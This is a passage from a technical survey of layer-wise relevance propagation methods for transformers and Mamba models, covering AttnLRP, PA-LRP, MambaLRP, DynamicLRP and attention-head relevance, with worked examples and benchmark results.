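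They also had a practical reason. Earlier transformer versions of LRP enforced conservation in the softmax by sharing the remainder equally among the scores or by passing each weight's relevance unchanged to its own score. Either method can assign relevance to a score of zero, and the next step divides by that score. Suppose the second score in the example is the sum of two query–key products, 1 and −1, and ε is one millionth. If the score receives a relevance of −0.15, the two products receive about −150,000 and 150,000. In Llama 2-7B, an open language model from Meta, relevance values under these two methods reached the order of 10¹⁵ on a question about Mount Everest. Under AttnLRP and CP-LRP, they stayed between −4 and 4.

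Dropping the remainder and dividing by the linear part alone avoids the division by zero in this case but can reverse signs. Raising the first score lowers the second weight, which raises the output because the second value is negative. The first score should therefore get positive relevance through the second weight. AttnLRP gives it 0.09, but dropping the remainder would give it −0.15.

### Linearisation error

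The comparison with a bias explains only part of the absorbed relevance. The rest is linearisation error, the difference between the softmax and its linear approximation. This error grows as a head concentrates on one position. The table separates the two parts for the same values, 2 and −1, with the second score fixed at 0. Its figures are illustrative calculations from the AttnLRP formulas, not results from the paper.

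| First score | Attention weights | Relevance at the weights | Passed to the scores | Absorbed by the equal-weight default | Absorbed by linearisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.847 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 10 | almost 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.0007 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In the first row, nearly all the absorbed relevance belongs to the default, as the argument for a bias requires. In the last row, most of it is approximation error. The softmax is flat there, so small changes in the score have almost no effect on its output, even though a large change could completely change where the head attends.

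This limits what AttnLRP adds to CP-LRP. In the earlier example about the red car and the blue bike, the second "car" steers a head towards the word "red". If the head puts almost all its weight on "red", the query receives almost no relevance under AttnLRP either. AttnLRP therefore explains least about where a head attends when the head puts almost all its weight on one token.

Achtibat and colleagues discuss saturation mainly for the final softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. A pass that starts from a probability near one may lose all its relevance at the first step. They suggest flattening the probabilities by raising the temperature, which divides the logits, but they did not test this and started all their LRP passes from logits. Inside attention, the values still receive their half of the relevance when the softmax is saturated, so the backward pass never stops entirely.

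### Adding a constant to the scores

The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding 1 to both scores in the example leaves the attention weights at 0.7 and 0.3 and the output at 1.1. But the softmax rule multiplies by the scores themselves, so the relevance assigned to them changes. The next table is another illustrative calculation that does not come from the paper.

| Constant added | Scores | Relevance of first score | Relevance of second score | Sum |
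|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.153 and −1 | −0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.847 and 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.847 and 1 | 0.58 | −0.32 | 0.27 |

Each key gets half of its score's relevance, so the second key can appear helpful, irrelevant or harmful while the model's behavior stays the same. This violates implementation invariance, which requires networks that compute the same function to have the same attributions.

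The effect on token scores depends on where the constant comes from. A learned bias in the key layer can add the same amount to every attention score, but the bias also absorbs the extra relevance one step further down, so the token scores do not change. If the constant comes from a component that all the token vectors share, the extra relevance can reach the tokens. In both cases, the query's total relevance stays the same because it is half of the sum, which does not change.

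Key-level relevance therefore does not reliably show whether a match helped or hurt the output. The bracketed expression in the softmax rule is a better guide. In all three rows, it is 0.315 for the first score and −0.315 for the second, correctly indicating that a slight increase in the first score would raise the output and a slight increase in the second would lower it.

### Normalisation, gates and expert routing

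AttnLRP uses the same rule for normalisation as CP-LRP. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean, so relevance passes through unchanged.

The Taylor derivation of this rule is largely a formality, and the evidence for the rule is its performance in tests. RMSNorm turns the vector (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13). With a stabilising constant of 10⁻⁶ inside the square root, the linear approximation at zero gives 3,000 for the first entry instead of 0.85. The derivation then adds the remainder, close to −3,000, back to the same entry. Since that entry is the only input left, it gets all the relevance however poor the approximation was.

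Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7B also multiply vectors in their MLP blocks. Each block computes two vectors from the same input, applies an activation function to one, and multiplies the two entry by entry, so the activated vector gates the other. AttnLRP assigns half of the product's relevance to each vector and propagates both halves back to the block's input.

Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it has several MLP blocks, called experts, at each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. A small routing layer scores the experts, keeps the highest scores and turns them into weights with a softmax. The output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs:

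output = Σᵢ softmax(TopK(W·x))ᵢ · MLPᵢ(x)

Mixture-of-experts routing has the same form as attention, so AttnLRP applies the same rules. If the two chosen experts have scores of 0.847 and 0 and outputs of 2 and −1, the experts receive 0.70 and −0.15 and the routing scores receive 0.27 and 0. The choice of experts remains partly unexplained, because relevance reaches only the chosen experts' scores and so cannot show which tokens kept another expert from being chosen.

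### The faithfulness tests of 2024

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on models that newer generations have since replaced. For Llama 2-7B, they replaced each removed token's embedding with zeros and measured the area between the LeRF and MoRF deletion curves, where a larger area is better. They used 4,000 samples each from IMDB movie reviews and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia task was to predict the next word after 512 tokens. For the reviews, they froze the model and trained only an added final layer, which classified 93% of reviews correctly.

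The AttnLRP paper tests Mixtral and Flan-T5-XL, a model from Google, on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages in which people have marked the answers. The test included only questions that the model answered correctly. Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token lies in the marked answer. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely the tokens with positive relevance match the whole marked answer.

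The comparison included GAE (under the name gradient-weighted attention rollout), Integrated Gradients and AtMan. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients at several points between a neutral input and the real one. AtMan suppresses the attention to one token at a time and measures the effect on the output.

| Method | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, top-1 | Mixtral, IoU | Flan-T5, top-1 | Flan-T5, IoU |
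|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| GAE | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

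AttnLRP clearly had the best deletion results on Llama 2, where the standard errors were about 0.05 for IMDB and 0.13 for Wikipedia. The question-answering results were more mixed. On Mixtral, AtMan matched the marked answers better than AttnLRP overall. On Flan-T5, AttnLRP tied with GAE on accuracy and only narrowly beat CP-LRP on both measures.

The SQuAD test also measures something different from faithfulness, because it assumes that the model relied only on the marked answer. The researchers acknowledge that this is not entirely accurate. A method could fail the test by correctly showing that the model used other words in the passage. A problem with deletion is that a text with zeros in place of some embeddings is unlike anything the model saw in training.

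To find the source of the improvement over CP-LRP, the researchers introduced the AttnLRP rules one type of layer at a time.

| Layers using AttnLRP rules | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, top-1 | Mixtral, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CP-LRP) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Attention and gated MLPs | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Attention, gated MLPs and routing | – | – | 0.96 | 0.72 |

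On Llama 2, only about half of AttnLRP's improvement over CP-LRP came from attention, and the rest from the gated MLPs. On Mixtral, attention added 20 percentage points of accuracy and routing added 18. The original CP-LRP paper did not cover gates or routing, so Achtibat and colleagues extended the method by treating both as constants. A good part of AttnLRP's advantage is therefore over their extension rather than the original method.

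The experiment also changed two things in attention at once, because AttnLRP halves the relevance of the values and sends the other half towards the softmax. The results do not separate the effects of the two changes, so they do not establish that the relevance propagated through the softmax is accurate.

### Vision transformers and the gamma rule

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them like tokens. With the epsilon rule in all linear layers, their heatmaps were noisy. The researchers attributed this to gradients that vary erratically in deep networks, a problem they did not see in language models. They reduced the noise with the gamma rule, which gives extra weight to contributions that have the same sign as the neuron's total. For a positive total, it is

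Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ + γ·zᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γ·Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

where the plus sign keeps positive contributions and sets negative ones to zero. For the earlier neuron with contributions of 5 and −4.99, the gamma rule with γ = 0.25 sends back 4.96 and −3.96 instead of 500 and −499. As γ grows, it approaches the z⁺ rule.

On 3,200 ImageNet photographs and the model ViT-B-16, the gamma rule raised the area between the deletion curves from 2.53 to 6.06 for CP-LRP and from 2.79 to 6.19 for AttnLRP. Nearly all of the improvement came from the linear layers, and the choice between the two methods made little difference. The methods' scores were also close on two larger vision transformers, at 7.17 against 6.97 and 6.06 against 5.99.

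The comparison with other methods needs some caution because Achtibat and colleagues chose the layer rules and the values of γ by running the same kind of deletion test. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from many altered copies of the image, scored 4.71 on ViT-B-16 with default settings apart from the neutral pixel value. For vision models where speed matters, they recommend blocking relevance at the softmax, as CP-LRP does.

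### Switching neurons on and off

Because AttnLRP gives every hidden neuron a relevance score, it can also help researchers choose which neurons to change. Achtibat and colleagues tried this on Phi-1.5. Given the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicted "Arctic". Beyond the first three layers, most of the neurons highly relevant to this prediction were in the middle layers. Neuron 3948 in the MLP block of layer 17, which responds to mentions of cold, stood out.

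This neuron's effect on the output can be examined by comparing the vector it adds to the residual stream with the output vectors of the vocabulary. The best matches concerned ice, cold places and winter sports.

The AttnLRP paper used the same method to find a neuron for sweets, number 5687 in layer 18, with the prompt "Children love to eat sugar and". With the cold neuron switched off and the sweets neuron strongly amplified, the model completed "Ice bears live in the" with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying neuron 4104 in layer 17, which responded to dryness, thirst and sand, changed the answer to "desert".

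These interventions show that the neurons can influence the output in the expected direction. They are weaker evidence that the relevance scores identified the neurons the model normally relies on, because a neuron that adds a vector for sweets will promote words about sweets if its activation is high enough, whether or not it mattered for the original prediction. Switching off the cold neuron alone would test this more directly, and comparing the effect with that of switching off low-relevance neurons would show whether the ranking was informative. The paper reports only a few examples and no such comparison.

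### Implementation and cost

AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the text's length. Perturbation methods that alter one token at a time need a forward pass for each token, but they use less memory because they don't have to store activations for a backward pass. Checkpointing reduces AttnLRP's memory use by storing only some activations and recomputing the others, which requires a second forward pass. Memory then grows with the square root of the number of layers.

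Achtibat and colleagues ran both approaches on four GPUs with 160 GB of memory in total. The perturbation method could handle Llama 2-70B at its full context of 4,096 tokens, but AttnLRP ran out of memory at longer contexts.

LXT (LRP-eXplains-Transformers) is the group's open-source library. Its original, explicit version replaces each layer's backward function so that PyTorch passes relevance backwards instead of gradients. The documentation page *Latent Feature Attribution* shows how to use this version to record the relevance of the residual stream at every layer.

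Arras and colleagues replaced this machinery with a modified Gradient×Input, which they describe as simpler and faster. Each AttnLRP rule corresponds to a small change in the forward code that leaves the model's output the same:

- In a product, both factors keep their values but pass back half of their gradients. Writing a factor as half of itself plus a detached copy of the other half has this effect.
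- The softmax stays as it is, because its rule is already Gradient×Input.
- Normalisation and activation functions need the same changes as in CP-LRP.

In the attention example, halving the gradients at each product gives the same scores as AttnLRP. The values pass through one product, with the attention weights, and get 0.70 and −0.15. The key and the query pass through two products, so each gets 0.534/4 = 0.13.

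LXT now also has an efficient version that works this way. It patches a standard model, and the user multiplies any layer's activations by their gradients to get relevance. The documentation for this version, also titled *Latent Feature Attribution*, applies it to Llama 3.1 8B and the text "I have 5 cats and 3 dogs. My cats love to play with my", for which the model predicts "dogs". In the early layers, relevance lies on the tokens for "cats" and "dogs", the start-of-text marker and, most strongly, the final "my". In later layers, it lies almost entirely on "my".

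Some of this pattern follows from the architecture, because the model computes the logit from the last position only, so all the relevance must be there at the output of the last layer. The layer at which relevance moves to the earlier words is more informative. The example rescales each layer so that its largest absolute score is 1, which makes the patterns easier to compare but hides any relevance that the softmax or the biases have absorbed.

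The example starts the backward pass with the logit's value instead of 1. This is correct for the explicit version, which propagates relevance. In the efficient version, which propagates gradients, it multiplies every score by the logit. The rescaling hides this factor too, but starting from 1 would keep the scores in the same units as the logit.

Both versions of LXT depend on code for particular model families. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which instead follows the graph of operations that the deep-learning library records during the forward pass. It starts at the output and processes each operation after all the relevance from the operations that use its result has arrived. This avoids rewriting each model, though every type of operation still needs a propagation rule.

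## Adding position encodings and other missing operations

Attention compares vectors without regard to word order, so a transformer also needs a position encoding, which marks where each token is in the sequence. CP-LRP and AttnLRP have no rule for assigning relevance to this encoding. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that this omission breaks conservation and leaves out a distinct part of the explanation.

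Their method, positional-aware LRP (PA-LRP), changes what counts as an input. Instead of one embedding per token, the input is a set of pairs:

(Eᵢ, (Pᵢ,₁, …, Pᵢ,K))

Eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and Pᵢ,ₖ is the position information that layer k uses for that token. Relevance that reaches a position item stops there. The rest of the pass follows AttnLRP.

### Encodings added at the input

BERT and GPT-2 learn one vector for each place in a text and add it to the embedding of the token that stands there. PA-LRP divides the relevance of the sum zᵢ with the epsilon rule:

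R(Pᵢ) = Pᵢ / (Eᵢ + Pᵢ + ε) · R(zᵢ)

If an embedding entry of 3 is added to the matching position entry of 1 and the sum has relevance 8, the word gets 6 and the position gets 2. The first transformers used absolute encodings made of sine and cosine values instead of learned ones. PA-LRP treats these values as a fixed table and applies the same rule, so relevance doesn't have to pass through the sine and cosine functions.

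A method that counts only the word's 6 units loses the position's 2, so it breaks conservation. The loss can be large. In DeiT, an image transformer, positions held 16.75% of the relevance in DeiT-Tiny, 22.39% in DeiT-Small and 9.22% in DeiT-Base.

Whether this breaks conservation depends on the definition, as it does for biases. A position vector is the same in every text, so it acts like a bias specific to one position. A method can also stop at the sum of the word and position vectors and assign all 8 units to the token, which conserves the total but doesn't separate the word's contribution from that of its position.

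### Rotary encodings

Llama models use rotary encodings, which work inside attention at every layer. They rotate each query and key, two entries at a time, by an angle proportional to the token's position. The match between a query and a key then depends on how far apart their tokens are.

AttnLRP can treat the rotation as a linear layer with fixed weights, so all the relevance of the rotated query passes to the original query. PA-LRP treats the rotation matrix as a second input and splits each product equally. Each position item therefore receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key:

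R(Pᵢ,ₖ) = ½ R(rotated query) + ½ R(rotated key)

For example, rotating the query (2, 1) by about 37 degrees (cosine 0.8, sine 0.6) gives (0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = (1, 2). We assume that each entry of the rotated query has relevance 2 and that the key at this position has none.

| Rotated entry | Product | Share of relevance | Half to the query | Half to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
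| First | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| First | −0.6 × 1 = −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Second | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sum | | 4 | 2 | 2 |

With a fixed rotation, the query would have received all 4 units. Both treatments conserve relevance at this step, so the conservation argument applies only to encodings that the model adds at the input. PA-LRP needs a different justification for Llama.

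PA-LRP then breaks conservation at the final step. To get one score per token, it adds only the positive relevance values of the embedding entries and of the position items from all layers. In the example, the rotation received 2 units but contributes 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.6 to the score. No token can have a negative score, so the method cannot show which words counted against the output.

Bakish and colleagues also cover ALiBi, an encoding that adjusts each matching score by an amount proportional to the distance i − j between two tokens. Their rule splits the relevance of this adjustment between the two position numbers. For positions 10 and 9 and a relevance of 1, the epsilon rule gives shares of 10 and −9. If both tokens move 100 places later, the shares become 110 and −109, although the distance and the model's output are unchanged. The formula in the paper also drops the minus sign, which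 makes the original shares 10 and 9.

The paper's second theoretical argument uses a two-token ALiBi model in which the query, key and value weights are zero and every value equals the same constant. Existing rules give both tokens zero relevance, while PA-LRP can assign relevance to their positions. But the example omits the softmax, which would make the attention weights sum to one. The output would then equal the constant whatever the tokens' positions. Zero is the correct relevance for the words with or without the softmax.

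### Gains over AttnLRP

The experiments used both tests from the 2022 CP-LRP paper. One restores tokens and measures the area under the activation curve, where higher is better. The other prunes tokens and measures the area under the curve of squared error, where lower is better. AttnLRP was the baseline, and a position-only variant left out the relevance of the embeddings. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama 2 and TinyLlama models on IMDB reviews and used Llama 3-8B without fine-tuning.

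| Model and task | Method | Restoring, activation | Restoring, error | Pruning, activation | Pruning, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, reviews | AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |
| | Position only | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.771 | 6.823 |
| | PA-LRP | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |
| TinyLlama, reviews | AttnLRP | 0.803 | 8.065 | 0.792 | 4.030 |
| | Position only | 0.788 | 3.918 | 0.788 | 3.947 |
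| | PA-LRP | 0.806 | 4.915 | 0.805 | 4.082 |
| Llama 3-8B, multiple choice | AttnLRP | 0.365 | 66.399 | 0.354 | 68.856 |
| | Position only | 0.374 | 61.014 | 0.364 | 63.141 |
| | PA-LRP | 0.377 | 61.285 | 0.368 | 63.424 |
| Llama 3-8B, next word | AttnLRP | 0.559 | 41.704 | 0.559 | 42.003 |
| | Position only | 0.557 | 40.538 | 0.556 | 40.800 |
| | PA-LRP | 0.562 | 40.474 | 0.561 | 40.735 |

PA-LRP beat AttnLRP in nearly every comparison, mostly by a small margin. Its error was 14.5% lower on Llama 2 in the restoring test, about 8% lower on multiple-choice questions and 3% lower on next-word prediction. On TinyLlama, PA-LRP reduced the error by 39%, but it did slightly worse than AttnLRP in the pruning test. The paper's text gives the TinyLlama reduction as 51%, which is the figure for the position-only variant.

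Much of the gain depends on collecting positive position relevance separately at each layer, which prevents negative scores in one layer from cancelling positive ones in another. When the researchers removed this step for Llama 2, the activation score in the restoring test fell to 0.759 and the pruning error rose to 7.158, both worse than AttnLRP's.

On DeiT and ImageNet photographs, PA-LRP kept the model's accuracy higher than AttnLRP did at all three model sizes when the least relevant patches were removed first. When the most relevant patches were removed first, AttnLRP did better in three of six comparisons. Position relevance covered more of the object, and the overlap with hand-drawn object outlines rose by 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points. Greater overlap doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate account of what the model used, though, because a model may recognise a bird from its beak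 alone.

### Position relevance and the question of which word mattered

A score that combines word and position relevance does not by itself show which word mattered. A learned position vector stays the same when the word at that position changes, so its relevance is evidence about the position. If a classifier gives extra weight to the end of a review, the last word may score highly even though almost any other word there would have too.

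With rotary encodings, the position items sit inside the network at every layer, and relevance that reaches them stops there instead of continuing to the input. In this respect, the position share is a partial pass. By the twentieth layer, the vector at the position of "car" may contain information from many earlier words, but PA-LRP credits all the relevance that stops there to "car".

This also helps explain why position-only scores did nearly as well as AttnLRP. Each score is half the relevance of a query and a key, which depend on the words, so it is not a score for position in the ordinary sense. The deletion tests can show that the combined ranking is useful, but they don't test the position share alone because they leave each masked token's position in place. Someone who wants to know which word mattered should report the embedding's relevance separately, with its sign.

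### State-space models

Mamba models have no attention to propagate through. They read a text in order and carry a state from token to token, so their cost grows in proportion to the text's length instead of its square. At step t, the model updates the state h with the new input x and produces an output y:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

A controls how much of the old state survives, B how much of the new input enters, and C what the model reads out. Mamba is called a "selective state-space model" because it computes all three from the input, so it can keep some tokens and discard others.

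Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, looked for the places where Gradient×Input changes the total relevance. They found three.

| Component | Effect of Gradient×Input | Change in MambaLRP |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU activation, x·σ(x) | Adds a term for the slope of σ | Holds σ(x) constant |
| Selective state update | Adds terms because A, B and C depend on the input | Holds A, B and C constant |
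| Gate, which multiplies the state-space output by a second branch | Doubles the relevance | Holds half of the product constant |

σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Holding σ constant gives the identity rule, and holding half of the gate's product constant gives AttnLRP's equal split. The treatment of the state update corresponds to CP-LRP's fixed attention weights and has the same weakness. Suppose the first token leaves a state of 4, and the second token halves that state and adds 1, so the model outputs 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3. The first token receives a relevance of 2 and the second receives 1. The second token lowered the output from 4 to 3, but its relevance is positive because no relevance passes through A.

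With the three changes, the token scores of Mamba-130M nearly added up to its output on SST-2 movie reviews. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to biases. On the same reviews, the area between the deletion curves for Mamba-2.8B was 1.157 with MambaLRP, −0.043 with Gradient×Input and 0.820 with a simpler LRP that corrected only the normalisation layers. For Vim-S, an image model built on Mamba, the area was 4.715 with MambaLRP, −0.018 with Gradient×Input and 2.548 with the simpler LRP.

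Leaving out one change at a time showed that they were far from equally important.

| Rules in use | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without the state-update rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

In the 2022 transformer experiments, holding the attention weights constant made little difference. The corresponding change in Mamba matters most, possibly because Mamba updates its state once per token and the extra terms accumulate.

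The researchers also used MambaLRP to see how far back in a text Mamba-130M uses information. They took 127 passages of up to 8,192 tokens and had the model generate ten more tokens for each. Most of the relevant tokens were among the last few, but others lay throughout the passage. When the model produced the year 1972 for an album's release, MambaLRP assigned relevance to dates much earlier in the text.

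### Rules for basic operations

Working out rules for each new architecture takes time. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias, 2025) avoids this with DynamicLRP, which attaches its rules to 47 basic tensor operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication.

The graph of operations that DynamicLRP follows lacks some of the numbers that LRP needs, because the library builds it to compute gradients. The derivative of a sum is 1 with respect to each term, so the library discards the terms after an addition. The LRP rule cannot divide the sum's relevance without them. DynamicLRP handles this with a "promise", a placeholder that postpones the division until the search further down the graph has recovered the missing values. A small graph shows the steps:

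| Node | Operation | Result | Does the library keep the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | ReLU | 4 | Yes |
| G | ReLU | 1 | Yes |
| H | Change the sign of G | −1 | No |
| J | Add F and H | 3 | No |

1. Relevance of 6 arrives at J. The terms 4 and −1 are missing, so J creates a promise with one branch for each.
2. The first branch reaches F and retrieves 4.
3. The second branch reaches H, which has no stored result. The branch records H's operation and its relevance rule and moves on to G, where it retrieves 1.
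4. The branch applies H's operation to the 1 and recovers −1.
5. J can now divide its relevance. The second share passes through H's recorded rule to G, and the ordinary pass resumes at F and G.

Residual connections can cause a deadlock, because one branch may need a value that lies beyond a node still waiting for the other branch. DynamicLRP resolves this by letting a branch read ahead for activations but holding back relevance until every input has arrived.

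Lee and colleagues prove that the method's running time grows at the same rate as an ordinary forward and backward pass. In RoBERTa-large, a language model whose graph has 1,465 nodes, the method creates 243 promises, and their search paths total 438 steps. It saves the paths, so later runs on the same architecture skip the search. The extra memory grows with the number of promises and the size of the largest stored activation.

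### Coverage and correctness

DynamicLRP had a rule for all but one of the 31,465 nodes in 15 models for text, images and sound. The exception was in Wav2Vec2, a speech model. Full coverage lets the pass run to the end without model-specific code, but it doesn't show whether each rule suits its place in the network.

Addition is an example. The paper divides relevance in proportion to absolute values:

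R(a) = |a| / (|a| + |b|) · R(a + b)

In the graph above, F gets 4.8 and H gets 1.2, instead of the 8 and −2 that the basic rule would give. These scores hide that H reduced the sum, which is the fault Bach and colleagues described in 2015. This fault can affect every addition in the residual stream.

The faithfulness results depend on the model. The first four rows of the next table give the area between the deletion curves, and the last two give the share of questions for which the top-scoring token was inside the model's predicted answer.

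| Model and task | Integrated Gradients | AttnLRP | DynamicLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNette photographs | 1.39 | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| ViT-B-16, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.10 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IMDB reviews | 1.77 | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Wikipedia | 1.68 | 3.16 | 2.59 |
| BERT, SQuAD v2 | 0.558 | 0.805 | 0.986 |
| RoBERTa-large, SQuAD v2 | 0.134 | – | 0.889 |

AttnLRP was clearly better on Llama. Lee and colleagues suggest that DynamicLRP finds the same signal but spreads relevance more evenly. That would not explain the gap, because deletion curves depend only on the order of the tokens, and flatter scores in the same order would have given the same result. Other possible causes are the addition rule and the gamma rule, which DynamicLRP used with γ = 1 in Llama's linear layers. The question-answering scores also call for caution, because these models use the vector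 at each token's position to score that token as a possible start or end of the answer, so the residual stream carries much of the relevance straight back to it.

Mamba is the clearest example of why full coverage does not guarantee correct attributions. DynamicLRP covers all 3,421 nodes of Mamba-130M, but its faithfulness comparison does not include Mamba. MambaLRP splits relevance equally at the gate and holds one factor constant in the state update, although both steps are multiplications. A single rule for multiplication cannot do both, and the wrong choice in the state update removed most of MambaLRP's faithfulness.

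## Stopping the backward pass early: relevance of attention heads

The simplest partial pass stops before it reaches the tokens. Voita, Talbot and colleagues used this kind of pass in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) to find the important attention heads in translation models.

In these models, an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation one token at a time. Each decoder layer attends to the tokens written so far and to the encoder's final vectors. The encoder has six layers with eight heads each, 48 in total. The researchers trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, each on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, a standard translation dataset. They trained another English–Russian model on 6 million pairs of subtitles.

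### From a predicted word to a head

The pass starts from the logit of the most probable next token and uses the rules of the 2017 translation study. Sums follow the basic rule. An element-wise product divides its relevance in proportion to its factors, so that factor u receives the share

u / Σ u′

The pass splits the relevance of a product between its two factors in proportion to their size, so factors of 0.7 and 2 receive 26% and 74%. This split depends on scale. If a model doubled the second factor and halved the next weight, its output would stay the same, but the shares would become 15% and 85%. The pass ignores non-linear activation functions.

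Voita and colleagues propagate relevance down through the decoder and into the encoder, stopping at the chosen encoder layer. They then sum the relevance of each head's output neurons, normalise the sums over the heads in the layer, and average the results over every generated token in a development set.

Suppose a layer has three heads with two output neurons each, and the neurons have relevances of 3 and 1, 2 and −1, and 0.5 and −0.5. The sums are 4, 1 and 0, so the heads' shares are 80%, 20% and 0%. As with token scores, a sum can be zero because positive and negative contributions cancel. The shares also can't be compared between layers, because they are normalised to add up to 100% in every layer, even one that most of the relevance bypasses through the residual stream.

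### Specialised heads

In each layer, a few heads had far more relevance than the rest. The researchers examined the attention patterns, especially those of the highly ranked heads, and found three roles.

| Role | Criterion or behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The largest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time | In practice this was always the previous or next token, with an average largest weight above 0.8 |
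| Syntactic | The head finds a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a guess from the usual distance between the words | The best head found a verb's subject 77% of the time on subtitles, against 45% for the guess |
| Rare words | The largest weight falls on the sentence's least frequent tokens | On subtitles, the head chose the rarest token in 66% of cases and one of the two rarest in 83% |

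The rare-word figures leave out sentences made up entirely of very common words. The syntactic results varied. On WMT, the best head for finding a verb's subject was right only 45% of the time, against 35% for the guess. The best head for linking a noun to its adjective barely beat the guess, at 74% against 72%.

Heads with higher "confidence", the average of a head's largest attention weight, mostly had higher relevance. The exception was the rare-word head, which was by far the most relevant head in the first layer of every model even though its attention was spread out. Relevance can therefore identify an important head that a search for concentrated attention would miss.

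### The pruning experiment

To test whether the remaining heads mattered, the researchers multiplied each encoder head's output by a learned gate, then continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. They kept the decoder fixed so it could not compensate for the pruned heads. By the end of training, almost every gate was fully open or fully closed.

With only 10 of its 48 encoder heads left, the English–Russian WMT model stayed within 0.15 points of its original BLEU score, which measures how closely translations match human ones. The subtitle model lost 0.25 points with only four encoder heads left. When the researchers also pruned the decoder's heads, the subtitle model kept 28 of 144 heads and its score fell from 32.4 to 32.27. A model trained from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer scored 31.84, so pruning a larger trained model worked better than training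 a smaller one.

Learned gates, rather than the 2019 relevance scores, decided which heads to remove, so the pruning experiment is an independent check on those scores. With 17 encoder heads left in the subtitle model, every role was still present, and positional and syntactic heads were among the last to be removed. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) incorrectly describes the scores as a means of pruning heads.

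This is stronger evidence that the roles matter than that the LRP ranking is accurate. The experiment did not compare the two orderings head by head, and the encoder kept learning during pruning. When few heads were left, some positional heads also began to track grammatical relations. Removing heads from an unchanged model in order of relevance would test the ranking directly.

### A late position is not an input token

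A truncated pass can show that a head mattered, but not which words supplied the information it passed on. The head's attention weights show only which positions it read from, and those positions may hold information from other words. As Chefer and colleagues note, each token accumulates more context every time the model applies self-attention.

For example, suppose a language model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". For simplicity, a single number represents the evidence for "Paris" at each position, starting at 3 for "Eiffel" and 1 for "Tower". In the first layer, a head adds the 3 from "Eiffel" to the 1 at "Tower", which gives 4. In the second layer, a head at the last position attends to "Eiffel" with weight 0.1 and "Tower" with weight 0.9, so its output is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.9.

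With the attention weights held constant, as in CP-LRP, the backward pass gives these scores:

| Where the pass stops | "Eiffel" | "Tower" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions read by the second layer | 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Input tokens | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 |

The truncated pass puts 92% of the relevance, or 3.6 units, at the position of "Tower". But three quarters of what that position holds came from "Eiffel", so 2.7 of those units move to "Eiffel" when the pass continues, bringing its share to 77% of the total. Setting the embedding of "Eiffel" to zero would lower the output by 3.0 if the attention weights stayed the same.

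Both rows are correct, but only the second is about words. The roles of the heads call for the same caution, because a syntactic head in the fifth layer may attend to the subject's position and pick up information that came from elsewhere in the sentence. In the first layer, each position holds only its own token's embedding and position encoding, so the rare-word head gets its information from the rare words themselves.

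### Comparing the source with the translation so far

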